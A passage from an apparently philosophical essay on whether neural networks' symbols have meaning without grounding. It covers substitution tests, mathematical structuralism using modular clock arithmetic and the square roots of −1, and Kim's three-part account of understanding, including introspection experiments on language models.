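| Causal-historical accounts | Its symbols may or may not refer, depending on where the text came from. | The new symbols may still refer, through the researcher's key. |
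| Williams | The structure represents things in the world only if the network's success depends on matching them. | The result may show which structures the model uses, but not what they represent. |

Scores on a substitution test are not enough to decide between all these views. The two networks trained on the same sums, which one trainer produced from numbers and the other from pentagons, can behave identically. Causal-historical accounts still allow their symbols to refer to different things, while conceptual-role accounts give no obvious reason to distinguish the two sets of symbols.

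Still, experiments can test some of the factual claims behind these views. On conceptual-role accounts, a new symbol should gain meaning as its relations become clear. This fits the results from the lexinvariant model that gradually inferred what "zat" stood for and the *In-Context Algebra* network that identified a new identity element in each sequence. The gap on kinship problems shows that defining a word doesn't always give it its full role at once.

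A stronger test would combine substitution with perception. Researchers could replace each word in a body of text with its own arbitrary symbol, train a network on the result, and then try to match the symbols to photographs without any paired examples. The Representational Alignment Hypothesis predicts that this should work about as well as with the original text, and a clear failure would count against it. Researchers could also connect a few symbols to photographs and test whether the relations are enough to match the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few such examples to align their internal structure with the real one. Harnad's supporters could also accept that result, since they expect grounding to spread through definitions. They would disagree with Piantadosi and Hill only about whether the symbols had meaning before any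 of them were connected to photographs.

### Do mathematical symbols need grounding?

Mathematics is the best case for the view that relations are enough for meaning. Structuralists in the philosophy of mathematics hold that a number is just a position in a structure. On this view, the number 1 is whatever comes after 0 in the sequence of whole numbers, and there is nothing else about it for a network to learn. Piantadosi and Hill similarly say that, in logic, a symbol means AND only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way.

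If structuralists are right, a network that has learned both of the clock's tables needs no contact with apples to have the mathematics of the clock. But structuralists do have to explain how two positions can be distinct when their relations don't distinguish them. The complex numbers contain two square roots of −1, called *i* and −*i*, and exchanging them leaves every fact about adding and multiplying complex numbers true. Mathematicians still count them as two numbers. Structuralists can reply that the structure has two positions there, even if we can't tell from it which is which. The same reply works for T and H when only the addition table is available.

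The clock is also a much smaller structure than ordinary arithmetic. B stands for the remainder that 2, 7, 12 and infinitely many other numbers leave after division by 5. A network could master both tables without learning anything specific to the number 2, because the tables don't distinguish 2 from 7.

Using mathematics also requires a system to connect the letters to something outside the tables, such as the positions of a clock hand when telling the time or apples when counting how many are left. Perfect knowledge of the tables would make either connection easy to extend once the system had a first link, but it can't supply that link.

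### One kind of understanding or several

Searle's question of whether a system understands allows only a yes or no answer. Kim proposes replacing it with three questions: whether the system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, whether it has some access to those states, and whether it has experiences.

The evidence on the second question is mixed. Kim describes experiments in which Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the pattern for a concept, such as "telescopes", into a model's internal activity and asked the model what it noticed. The most capable model identified the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, far more often than when the inserted pattern was random. Song and colleagues used a different test on 21 open models and found no sign that a model knew more about its own linguistic knowledge than a similar model did. Kim leaves the third question open.

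Kim places the Chinese Room high on experience, because there is a conscious person inside, and close to zero on the other two. Neither placement is convincing. The person has experiences, but not the experience of following a Chinese conversation. And a rulebook that can answer any question as well as a native speaker must contain a lot of structure, even if the person using it can't see it.

It is still useful to separate whether a network knows the relations from whether knowing them amounts to meaning or understanding. Substitution tests suggest dividing the first question further, because networks in these experiments often had some of the relevant abilities without the others. Those abilities were completing a group table, recognising the identity element in new letters, chaining facts together by associativity, and giving the answer that the written steps lead to.
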